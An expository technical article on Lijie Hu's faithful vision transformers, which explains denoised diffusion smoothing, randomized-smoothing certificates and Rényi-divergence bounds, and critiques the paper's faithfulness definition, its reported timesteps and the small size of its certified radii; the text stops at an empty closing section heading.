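# Lijie Hu's work on faithful vision transformer explanations through denoised smoothing

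## Why attention maps can mislead, and how Hu defines a faithful one

Faithful vision transformers (FViTs) are image classifiers whose predictions and explanations should both stay nearly the same when someone slightly alters the input picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. To make an FViT from an ordinary model, they add random noise to the picture, remove the noise with a diffusion model, and classify the result. The explanation is an attention map, which shows the regions the classifier apparently relied on.

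### From patches to a heat map

The vision transformer (ViT) takes its design from language models. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and treated each patch as a word. A picture of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 by 224 picture with 16 by 16 patches becomes a sequence of 196. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the "Base" version), adds information about the patch's position, and puts a classification token, which represents no part of the picture, at the front of the sequence. It makes its prediction from the final state of that token.

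The patches then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base version, where they exchange information through self-attention. For every patch, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The more closely one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more information the first patch takes from the second. The softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Each layer does this twelve times in parallel, so the model produces 144 square tables of weights for a single picture.

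A heat map needs one number per patch, a list known as the attention vector, and there are several methods for computing it from the tables. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who repeated some of Hu's experiments, describe the common ones. Raw Attention uses only the last layer's weights. Rollout averages the parallel tables within each layer and then multiplies the layers together. *Protego* (2025) gives the multiplication as $\tilde A(l_i) = A(l_i)\,\tilde A(l_{i-1})$, where $A(l_i)$ is the table of layer $i$. If the token draws on patch 5 in the last layer, and patch 5 drew on patch 9 in the layer before, Rollout assigns some weight to patch 9. Transformer Attribution, the method Hu and her coauthors use, also includes gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes inside the model. These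 methods can produce different heat maps for the same picture, so a heat map depends on the chosen method as well as the attention weights.

### Small changes, large effects

The FViT paper measures the size of a change to a picture in two ways. The $\ell_2$ size is the straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, say between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, the default strength of attack in the FViT experiments, gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of about 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 12. Changing just one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 by both measures.

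Faint, spread-out changes to a picture are enough to move a heat map. Hu and colleagues show an example in which a slight disturbance shifts the attention to the wrong region. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) altered pictures almost invisibly and got dramatically different explanations from a ViT and from an older kind of network, while the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The effect was stronger on the ViT. Their maps came from gradient-based and related methods, not from attention weights, so the result bears on heat maps in general. Pesce and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses such a map to see why a system diagnosed a disease. If the diagnosis is correct but the map is corrupted, the clinician may look for the wrong cause and prescribe the wrong treatment.

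### Hu's aims and the earlier work on text

Lijie Hu earned a master's degree in mathematics in Beijing and, in 2025, a doctorate in computer science at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. She is now an assistant professor at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. One of the goals on her homepage is "usable" explainable AI, meaning a service for understanding models that is "characterized by faithfulness". She lists the FViT paper there under "stability". The main dispute about the paper is whether faithfulness and stability are the same thing.

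The work on stable attention began with language. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a one-line film review, "This film is just plain horrible", which a classifier with ordinary attention rated negative with 99.9% confidence. When "film" was changed to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible", the same classifier rated the review positive with 59.2% confidence and produced a different heat map. SEAT, short for Stable and Explainable Attention, replaces the attention weights with new ones. These must keep the predictions close to the original model's, rank mostly the same words highest, and keep the predictions stable when the new weights are disturbed. In tests on three kinds of language model and four text datasets, SEAT gave far steadier explanations with almost no loss of accuracy.

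In the paper's impact statement, Hu and colleagues point out that vision transformers are a major component of large vision-language models, which handle both images and text, and suggest that their FViT method could make such models harder to manipulate. They extend this hope to the "superalignment of emergent superintelligences", which means keeping AI systems far more capable than people in line with human intentions. The paper's experiments cover only image classification and segmentation.

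### The definition

They divide faithfulness into two properties. An explanation is complete if it covers everything relevant to the prediction, and stable if slight disturbances don't change it. They write that attention is already complete, so only its stability needs improvement, but they don't test its completeness at that point. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) for the meaning of faithfulness, yet Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting that a method is "inherently interpretable" until someone verifies the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg used attention as their example because several studies of language models had cast doubt on it.

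The definition itself is short. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a picture $x$ into an attention vector $f(x)$, and let $\bar y(x)$ be the prediction that follows, a list of probabilities over the possible classes. Then $f$ is an $(R, D, \gamma, \beta, k, \|\cdot\|)$-faithful attention module if, for every picture $x$ and every altered picture $x'$ with $\|x - x'\| \le R$,

$$V_k(f(x'), f(x)) \ge \beta \quad \text{and} \quad D(\bar y(x), \bar y(x')) \le \gamma .$$

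A ViT with such a module is called an FViT. The norm $\|\cdot\|$, either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, measures the size of a change, and $R$ is the largest size the guarantee covers. The number $k$ is how many top-ranked patches are considered, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of them that must stay in the top $k$ after the change. $D$ measures the distance between two predictions, and $\gamma$ is the greatest distance allowed. Hu and coauthors describe a module with a larger $\beta$ or a smaller $\gamma$ as more robust "and thus" more faithful.

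$V_k$ is the top-k overlap, the number of patches that appear in the top $k$ of both vectors, divided by $k$. Take five patches with attention (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10) and $k = 3$. The top three are patches 1, 2 and 3. Suppose an attack changes the vector to (0.28, 0.12, 0.24, 0.22, 0.14), so the top three become patches 1, 3 and 4. Patches 1 and 3 are in both sets, so the overlap is 2/3, which passes if $\beta$ is 0.6 and fails if $\beta$ is 0.8. The overlap depends only on which patches are in the top three, not on their order or the size of their attention values. The vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002) therefore overlaps perfectly with the original, although nearly all its attention is on one patch.

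Because the overlap ignores magnitude, predictions need a separate condition. Hu and colleagues compare the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which rank the four patches identically, so the overlap is 1 for every $k$. Suppose a crude classifier adds up the attention on each object, and the image has a cat in patches 1 and 2, a dog in patch 3 and background in patch 4. The first vector would give the cat 0.3 and the dog 0.5, while the second would give the cat 1.0 and the dog 0.9. The prediction would change from dog to cat even though the ranking stayed the same.

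Stable predictions do not guarantee stable maps either. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen tested the common belief that if a classifier withstands attacks, its explanations do too, and found that the two are decoupled. This supports Hu's decision to state both conditions.

For $D$ the authors choose the Rényi divergence. Between two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

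$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_i Q_i \left(\frac{P_i}{Q_i}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1 .$$

The divergence is zero when the lists agree and grows as they differ more. A higher order $\alpha$ gives more weight to the outcomes on which they differ most. Suppose a model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. With $\alpha = 2$, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.06, while a shift to 40% and 60%, which changes the answer, gives about 0.71. If $\gamma$ is small enough, the most probable class cannot change.

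### Does stability amount to faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They find that the literature connects stability to faithfulness by assuming that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions on them. Under this assumption, an explanation method that gives different explanations for such inputs is unfaithful. They add that this test is better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, since a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They also say that dissimilar decisions should get dissimilar explanations, a requirement the FViT definition does not include.

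Because of this omission, an attention map can meet the definition without showing what the classifier used. For example, an attention module could return the same vector for every image, with the highest weight in the top left corner and weights that decrease from there. The overlap would then always be 1, for any $k$ and any radius $R$. If the classifier also labeled every image "cat", the second condition would hold with $\gamma = 0$. This model would meet the definition of an ideal FViT, even though its map highlights a corner that the classifier never used.

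Hu and colleagues certainly do not want this. Shortly before the definition, they write that an explanation should be sensitive to changes in important patches as well as steady under noise, but the definition's conditions require only steadiness. The definition also drops SEAT's requirement that the explanation stay close to the original attention. In 2022, Hu and colleagues had criticised another team's robust attention for lacking this requirement. They argued that without closeness to the original weights, nothing ensured that the robust ones explained anything.

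Kurek and colleagues also find that the definition seems to stress only stability, and they would rather call the result a "robust ViT". They present proximity, connectedness and stability as the accepted criteria of faithfulness, but these are a poor standard here because they come from a paper on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ to change the model's decision. Their label still fits, and Jacovi and Goldberg give a better reason for it.

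A map that moves may also be correct. In the example that opens the FViT paper, the disturbance changes both the prediction and the map. If the attack makes the model rely on the wrong region, a map that highlights that region is accurate, and a map that stayed on the animal would hide what had gone wrong.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that making an explanation more stable can make it less faithful. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the robustness of the model it explains, so a robust model already has robust explanations. This is in tension with Chen's finding that one can be robust without the other. A model that is not robust can be combined with a kernel, which in effect averages it over nearby inputs. This makes the explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove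 that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of a picture, and they support the result with tests on six explanation methods and four model architectures. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) similarly reports that noise makes SmoothGrad's maps steadier and that heavier noise takes them further from the original gradient map.

Hu's method also adds noise, so Tan and Tian's question of whether stability makes an explanation less faithful applies to it too. The answer depends on which model one wants explained. If a hospital runs the whole pipeline, including the noise and the denoiser, and reads the map as an explanation of that pipeline, the map may well be stable without being less faithful. If the hospital reads the map as an explanation of the original ViT, the map describes a surrogate instead. Mehrpanah (2025) makes this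 point about SmoothGrad in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, since SmoothGrad gets its cleaner pictures by creating a surrogate for the network. The proof for SmoothGrad does not automatically apply to a method that includes a diffusion model, and the FViT paper does not discuss Tan and Tian's result.

Hu and colleagues' best reply is that an unstable explanation lets noise interfere with understanding and is unreliable for diagnosing models. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a classifier recognises dogs by the dog or by the lawn. If an invisible change to the image shifts the map from one to the other while the answer remains "dog", the engineer can't tell from either map which one the classifier relies on. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful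 ones, but grants that an interpretation's stability could vary a good deal with the criterion of faithfulness.

The reply makes a good case that faithfulness requires stability, but not that stability is all it requires. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the two as separate quantities that a designer has to balance. The definition does meet one of Jacovi and Goldberg's standards. They wanted degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, possibly for neighbourhoods of similar inputs, and $R$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can be adjusted in that way, though they grade stability. Restoring the overlap condition from SEAT would rule out the map that never changes. The definition's value would then depend on how good an explanation ordinary attention is, which brings back the question of completeness that the authors took as given.

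## How an image is noised and denoised before the transformer sees it

Hu and colleagues use Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS) to turn an ordinary vision transformer into an FViT. DDS changes only the image that enters the transformer. Most of its parts come from earlier work on classifiers, which aimed to stabilize the prediction rather than the explanation map.

### Drowning an attack in noise

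Randomized smoothing builds a steady classifier out of an unsteady one. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one takes any classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise to every value in the picture $x$, and records the answer. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often over all such noisy copies:

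$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each value. A slightly altered picture produces almost the same collection of noisy copies as the original, so the share of copies that $f$ labels "cat" cannot differ much between the two. If "cat" wins by a wide enough margin on the original, it must also win on the altered picture. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

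$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32. For scale, a change of size 1 could shift a thousand values by 8/255 each.

The theorem holds for any $f$, including networks of any size. However, nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they must be estimated from samples, and the guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty. The network must also classify the noisy copies correctly, which usually means training it on noisy images. Even so, the best smoothed classifier in the 2019 paper had a certified accuracy of only 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

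Hu and colleagues warn that standard noise can also greatly change an attention map and make it misleading. When a transformer trained on clean photographs receives an image with grain in every patch, the matches between queries and keys can shift for reasons unrelated to the object.

### Taking the noise out again

One remedy is to put a denoiser between the noise and the classifier. Salman and colleagues did this in 2020 with denoisers they had trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead, a type of network best known for generating images. During training, a diffusion model receives pictures at many graded noise levels, called timesteps, and learns to recover the originals. At timestep $t$ the noisy picture is

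$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls as $t$ grows. This $\alpha_t$ has nothing to do with the order $\alpha$ of the Rényi divergence.

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image without scaling the image, while the diffusion formula also scales the image down by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. The two match when the noisy image is multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at the timestep $t^*$ where $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a new $f$.

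Carlini and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier, an approach they write needs "no new technical ideas". It reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Training on many noise levels seems to explain part of the gain over purpose-built denoisers. On small images with $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier reached 60.1% accuracy with a diffusion model trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

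They also found that one denoising step usually works better than many. An image generator repeatedly estimates the clean picture, mixes the estimate with the noisy one and adds a little fresh noise. The fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gap with invented details, so the final picture looks sharp but may show something else. The first estimate is blurry but mostly true to the original. *DiffSmooth* (2023) supports this with a proof that a single step approximates the average of the pictures the model might generate, and that this average is close to the original under mild conditions. Multiple steps can still be more accurate if they add no fresh noise. With such a sampler, 18 steps gave a vision transformer 73.1% accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$, against 71.6% for one step. Invented details are a particular worry for a heat map, since the transformer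 could attend to an ear that was never in the photograph.

### Algorithm 1

The procedure of Hu and colleagues has five steps.

1. Choose the noise level $\sigma$. Their default is 8/255, about an eighth of the lowest level that Carlini's team used.
2. Find the timestep $t^*$ at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$.
3. Add the noise and rescale: $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x + \delta)$, with $\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
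4. Denoise the result to get $\hat x$.
5. Pass $\hat x$ to the transformer and read off the attention vector.

Only the last step of the method is new. Carlini's version, called "Diffusion Denoised Smoothing", ends with a class label, and Kurek and colleagues describe Algorithm 1 as an adaptation of it. *Beyond Classification* (2025) also keeps the noising and denoising but changes the task that follows. Hu's team applied the method to attention and proved that the top-ranked patches stay stable.

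The result of a single run depends on the random draw, so the method repeats the steps and combines the results. Algorithm 2, which calculates the certified radius, averages the attention vectors. For the heat maps, Hu and colleagues drop the lowest 10% of each map and then take the highest value at each location across all maps. The heat maps therefore show a different quantity from the one Algorithm 2 certifies. For example, if a patch scores 0.9 in one map and 0.1 in nine others, the average is 0.18 but the maximum is 0.9.

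The default noise is also no larger than the default attack, so Cohen's explanation that large noise drowns out a small attack fits this setting poorly. The denoiser probably provides much of the protection, since an attack is a faint pattern that a model of natural photographs tends to remove. In the FViT paper's ablation, performance fell further without the denoiser than without the noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

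### Forty-five steps or one?

Hu and colleagues report that noise of 8/255 requires $t^* = 45$ "backward steps", but their own formula gives a smaller number. In their schedule, the noise added at step $t$, $\beta_t$, rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and $\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$. Diffusion models usually take pixel values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so the noise doubles to 16/255. The formula then requires $\alpha_t \approx 0.996$, which the schedule reaches at about step 16. Without the doubling, the answer is about step 6.

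All five timesteps in the paper fit a different calculation, which uses the single-step $\beta_t$ where the formula needs the cumulative $1-\alpha_t$.

| Noise level | Reported $t^*$ | $t^*$ from the formula (pixels −1 to 1) | $t^*$ with single-step $\beta_t$ (pixels 0 to 1) | Reported seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 4/255 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.318 |
| 8/255 | 45 | 16 | 45 | 0.320 |
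| 12/255 | 107 | 26 | 107 | 0.325 |
| 16/255 | 193 | 35 | 193 | 0.333 |

Step 45 corresponds to noise of about 20/255, two and a half times the stated 8/255. If the code adds noise of 8/255 but denoises as though the noise were 20/255, it may smooth away real detail. If it adds the amount that belongs to step 45, the experiments used much more noise than the paper states.

The timings also make it doubtful that the model ran 45 times. Between $t^* = 8$ and $t^* = 193$, the number of steps grows 24-fold, but the time per sample grows by only 5%. A single pass with 45 as the noise setting would explain this. In that case, the method denoises the same way Carlini's team did, and "45 backward steps" is the wrong description.

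### The cost

Hu and colleagues call the method "quite fast" and promising for large-scale use because it takes 0.32 seconds per sample, or 3.2 seconds for the 10 samples in their timing test. They also suggest repeating the denoising up to 100,000 times for robustness, which would take almost nine hours per picture at the same speed. Carlini's team used 10,000 samples per ImageNet picture to certify a class label.

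Kurek and colleagues timed a whole segmentation run, which used the heat maps for 4,276 pictures as outlines of the objects. The run took 3,388 seconds, a little under an hour, with Transformer Attribution alone. With DDS it took 36,494 seconds, just over ten hours, although they used only two noisy copies per picture, the number in Hu's demonstration code. They conclude that it is "hard to argue for the efficiency" of a method that multiplies the runtime for a few percentage points of pixel accuracy.

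Their extra time comes to about 3.9 seconds per noisy copy, twelve times Hu's figure. Part of the gap may come from their setup, since they used half of an A100 graphics processor and denoised one picture at a time. But they also list 45 backward steps among their settings, and if their code ran the model 45 times, that alone could explain the difference. They propose smaller denoisers and fewer steps to reduce the time. Carlini's results suggest one step would be enough, which would remove most of the extra time they measured.

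The energy figures are less reliable than the runtimes. For Transformer Attribution, DDS raised the estimated emissions from 98 to 471 grams of carbon dioxide, about fivefold. For GradCAM, another way of making heat maps, estimated emissions rose from 31 to 655 grams, more than twentyfold, though the two methods used the same denoising and had nearly equal runtimes.

The choice of denoiser remains open. In *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025) tried several diffusion models in DDS and reported that the original paper's main claims still hold.

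### In what sense Gaussian noise is near-optimal

A different kind of noise might give the same guarantee with less damage to the picture. Hu and colleagues argue that there is little to gain. They measure noise by $\tau$, the expected size of its largest entry anywhere in the picture. By their Theorem 5.2, any noise that protects against $\ell_2$ changes up to $R$, with a prediction distance of at most $\gamma$, must have

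$$\tau \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,R}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the Rényi order and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. Gaussian noise needs this amount times a factor that grows with the logarithm of $d$, the number of values in the picture. Over the 150,528 values of a standard picture, the largest random draw is typically about five times $\sigma$. "Optimal" therefore refers to the amount of noise a guarantee requires. It does not mean that Gaussian noise gives the best accuracy or the most truthful map.

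The proof borrows from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. It treats the picture as a database with one record. If the noise hides which of many nearby pictures was the original, nobody can recover every pixel value accurately, so the noise must be large in at least one pixel.

This argument requires the noisy pictures to be hard to tell apart, which is a stronger condition than stable attention. An attention map that never changes, for example, is stable without any noise. So the result applies only to certificates that rely on indistinguishable noisy pictures.

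The condition that $\alpha$ be "sufficiently large" is also a problem. If the noise has density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|_2/b}$, shifting a picture by at most $R$ changes this density by a factor of at most $e^{R/b}$, so the Rényi divergence is at most $R/b$ for every order. Setting $b = R/\gamma$ then gives the required protection with a fixed, finite amount of noise, while the supposed minimum grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. The near-optimality can therefore hold only for a limited range of orders.

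Theorem 5.4 makes the corresponding claim for $\ell_\infty$ changes. An attacker who may shift all $d$ values by $R$ can make a change with an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{d}\,R$, so the noise should grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The appendix gives a minimum of order $R\sqrt{\alpha d}/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which matches Gaussian noise up to the logarithm. The main text puts $\sqrt d$ in the denominator instead, which is presumably a misprint, because Gaussian noise would then exceed the minimum by a factor of more than 150,000.

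### Reuse in medical imaging

Hu has since applied DDS to another kind of explanation. In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) start from a model that scores a medical image on concepts a person can understand, such as "a nucleus" for a blood cell. The model combines these scores with the transformer's ordinary features to make a diagnosis. The new method uses Algorithm 1 almost unchanged, but the last step returns the concept scores instead of the attention vector. The definition also carries over, but a module that meets its two conditions is now called "stable" instead of "faithful". Hu, Lai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their stability tests that the model is faithful.

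Those tests separate the effects of the noise and the denoiser. Under an attack of 8/255 on pictures of skin lesions, the concept scores changed by 41% of their original size without DDS, 37% with noise alone, 30% with the denoiser alone and 16% with both. On blood cells the figures were 72%, 63%, 46% and 44%, so adding noise to the denoiser helped little there. The accuracy results need more caution because the paper reports two figures for the model without DDS under a stronger attack on the skin pictures, 95.28% in one comparison and 92.56% in another.

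## What the mathematical guarantee covers and how large it is

The proof behind DDS gives an upper limit on how far an alteration of the picture can shift the output of the noisy pipeline. If that limit is below the smallest shift that would push too many patches out of the top k or change the predicted class, neither can happen.

### From noise to a guarantee

Take a picture $x$ and an altered version $x'$ at $\ell_2$ distance $R$, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both. The noisy copies form two overlapping clouds, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) gives the Rényi divergence between them:

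$$D_\alpha\big(\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(x',\sigma^2 I)\big) = \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the noise cuts the divergence to a quarter. By the data-processing inequality, putting both noisy pictures through the same procedure cannot increase it. Someone who sees only the attention maps therefore cannot tell the two pictures apart more easily than someone who sees the noisy pictures. The inequality holds for every procedure, so the proof uses no facts about the diffusion model or the transformer.

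It remains to find out how much divergence a change in the ranking requires. Let $w$ be the attention vector averaged over the noisy copies, and let $k_0 = \lfloor (1-\beta)k \rfloor + 1$ be the smallest number of replacements that breaks the overlap condition. The cheapest way to break it is to level the $k_0$ weakest patches inside the top $k$ with the $k_0$ strongest patches outside. If $S$ is this group of $2k_0$ patches, the divergence needed is

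$$E_\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\Big(2k_0\, m_\alpha + \sum_{i\notin S} w_i\Big), \qquad m_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{i\in S} w_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

which is a shorter way of writing the expression in the FViT paper. Theorem 5.1 then asks for enough noise to satisfy

$$\sigma^2 \ge \max\left\{\frac{\alpha R^2}{2E_\alpha},\; \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}\right\}.$$

The first term protects the ranking, and the second keeps the distance between the predictions within $\gamma$.

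Theorem 4.4 translates $\gamma$ into a statement about the predicted class. If the two likeliest classes have probabilities $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$, the likeliest class stays the same when

$$\gamma \le -\ln\left(1-p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}+2\Big(\tfrac12\big(p_{(1)}^{1-\alpha}+p_{(2)}^{1-\alpha}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right).$$

The same reasoning applies to classes as to patches, since an alteration must make the top two classes tie before it can swap them. Every order $\alpha$ above 1 gives a valid bound, so Algorithm 2, which computes the radius for a given picture, searches over all of them. It finds the largest radius for the ranking and the largest for the class, then returns the smaller of the two.

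### A missing step

The proof in the FViT paper skips a step between the individual attention vectors and their average. Each noisy copy of a picture has its own attention vector, and the data-processing inequality compares two distributions of such vectors. The formula for $E_\alpha$ instead compares two averaged vectors, treating each as a list of probabilities. Hu and colleagues use the same symbol for the distribution and the averaged vector.

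One more random draw extends the bound on the divergence to the averaged attention vector. Suppose we add noise to the picture, denoise it, compute the attention vector, and then pick a single patch with probability equal to its attention weight. Over all the noise draws, the probability of picking a given patch is its average weight, so the averaged vector is exactly the distribution of the picked patch. Picking a patch is just another processing step, so the bound still holds.

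The argument requires the weights in each map to be non-negative and sum to one, as softmax weights do. However, Hu's team's formula for the attention module outputs transformed patch features instead of softmax weights, and Transformer Attribution, which they use in the experiments, combines the weights with gradients. Dropping negative values and rescaling each map to sum to one before averaging would meet the requirement.

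In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021), whose proof Hu's team follows, Liu, Chen and colleagues solved this problem by discarding the original values. In each noisy map, the highest-ranked pixel gets a fixed score, the next gets a slightly lower one, and so on, with the scores adding up to one. The final map is the average of these scores. On photographs with marked objects, the top pixels of these maps were about 10% more stable under attack than those of an earlier certified method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, and fell on the objects more often.

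### How large the radius is

The FViT paper gives no table of certified radii, but its formulas make an example easy to work out. Take four patches with average attention (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), $k = 2$ and $\beta = 0.9$. A single replacement would reduce the overlap to one half, so $k_0 = 1$, and the patches at risk are those with 0.3 and 0.2. The best order here is $\alpha$ close to 1, where the cheapest change moves both to 0.25. The divergence this requires is

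$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.25}\approx 0.0101,$$

and setting it equal to $R^2/2\sigma^2$ gives $R \approx 0.142\,\sigma$. With the default noise of 8/255, that is 0.0045 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

An ordinary digital picture stores colour values in steps of 1/255, or one grey level. The radius of 0.0045 is about 1.1 grey levels, so the guarantee covers a change of one level in a single colour value. If two values change by one level each, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 1.4 levels and the guarantee no longer applies.

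The prediction has far better protection. If the noisy copies fall into two classes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the best Rényi order is about 1.4 and the radius is $1.91\,\sigma$, or 0.06. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives $2.33\,\sigma$ for the same probabilities, so using the Rényi divergence shrinks the radius by almost a fifth. However, the Rényi method can handle the ranking of patches as well as the class.

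The ranking radius is smaller because it depends on the gap between patch weights, not class probabilities. When one replacement is enough to break the condition, the radius is roughly $\sigma(a-b)/\sqrt{a+b}$, where $a$ is the weight of the last patch inside the top $k$ and $b$ is the weight of the first patch outside. A good denoiser can push a class probability towards 1, but there is no reason to expect it to separate the weights of two neighbouring patches that both show part of the same dog.

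Real maps have 196 patches, which usually leaves smaller gaps between their attention values. If attention falls in equal steps from the first patch to the last, with $k = 20$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so that three replacements break the condition, the radius is about $0.0023\,\sigma$, or a fiftieth of a grey level. The radius is larger when attention is concentrated. With $k = 1$, a top patch at 0.6 and the runner-up at 0.1, it is about $0.63\,\sigma$, or five grey levels in one colour value.

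### Against the attacks in the experiments

The default attack in the FViT experiments, a shift of up to 8/255 in every colour value, can reach an $\ell_2$ size of about 12.2. This is about 2,700 times the ranking radius of the four-patch example and 200 times its prediction radius. Raising the noise until the example's ranking guarantee covered this attack would take a standard deviation of about 86, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no denoiser could recover a picture from that much noise.

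For $\ell_\infty$ changes, Theorem 5.3 replaces $R^2$ with $dR^2$, where $d$ is the number of colour values, so the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 388 here. Algorithm 2 instead divides the radius by $d$. This error is conservative, but it makes the radius another 388 times smaller than the theorem allows.

| What must stay the same | $\ell_2$ radius | The same, in grey levels | $\ell_\infty$ radius by Theorem 5.3, in grey levels | $\ell_\infty$ radius by Algorithm 2, in grey levels |
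|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two patches | 0.0045 | 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.000008 |
| Predicted class | 0.060 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| *Default attack, for comparison* | *12.2* | *3,100* | *8* | *8* |

The smallest possible change to a stored picture is one grey level, so in this example the $\ell_\infty$ guarantee covers only the unaltered picture. If the experiments used noise of 20/255, as the reported timestep suggests, all the radii would be 2.5 times as large, but the conclusion would be the same. A certified radius is a lower limit, so a small radius doesn't mean that the attack succeeds. A map may well stay stable far beyond it, but only experiments can provide evidence of that.

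Liu and colleagues appear to avoid the loss of $\sqrt d$ by changing the shape of the noise. For a shift of 0.03 in every value, with noise of 0.1, they report a guaranteed overlap of 51% and a measured overlap of 66%. But in their proof, they calculate the divergence for a shift in a single value and apply it to the whole picture. With independent noise in each value, the divergences add up, so an equal shift in every value multiplies the single-value divergence by the number of values. This problem does not affect their guarantee for $\ell_2$ changes, which Hu's team builds on.

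### One picture at a time

Hu and colleagues write that DDS can "directly transform ViTs into FViTs". Their definition makes this hard, because its conditions must hold for every picture. Suppose $\beta$ is so high that no patch may leave the top $k$. Any picture can be turned into any other through a series of changes smaller than $R$. If none of these changes may alter the top $k$, all pictures must share the same top patches. A module therefore meets this version of the definition only if its map always highlights the same places.

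This conclusion does not follow for a lower $\beta$, because the top patches can then change gradually along the way. But Theorem 5.1 still requires its condition to hold for every picture, and when the patches on either side of the cut-off have equal weights, $E_\alpha$ is zero and no finite amount of noise is enough. The guarantee makes more sense for one picture at a time, which is how Algorithm 2 applies it. A user then learns that the map for that picture is stable within a certain radius, but the radius for a different picture may be close to zero.

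### The corrections by Kurek and colleagues

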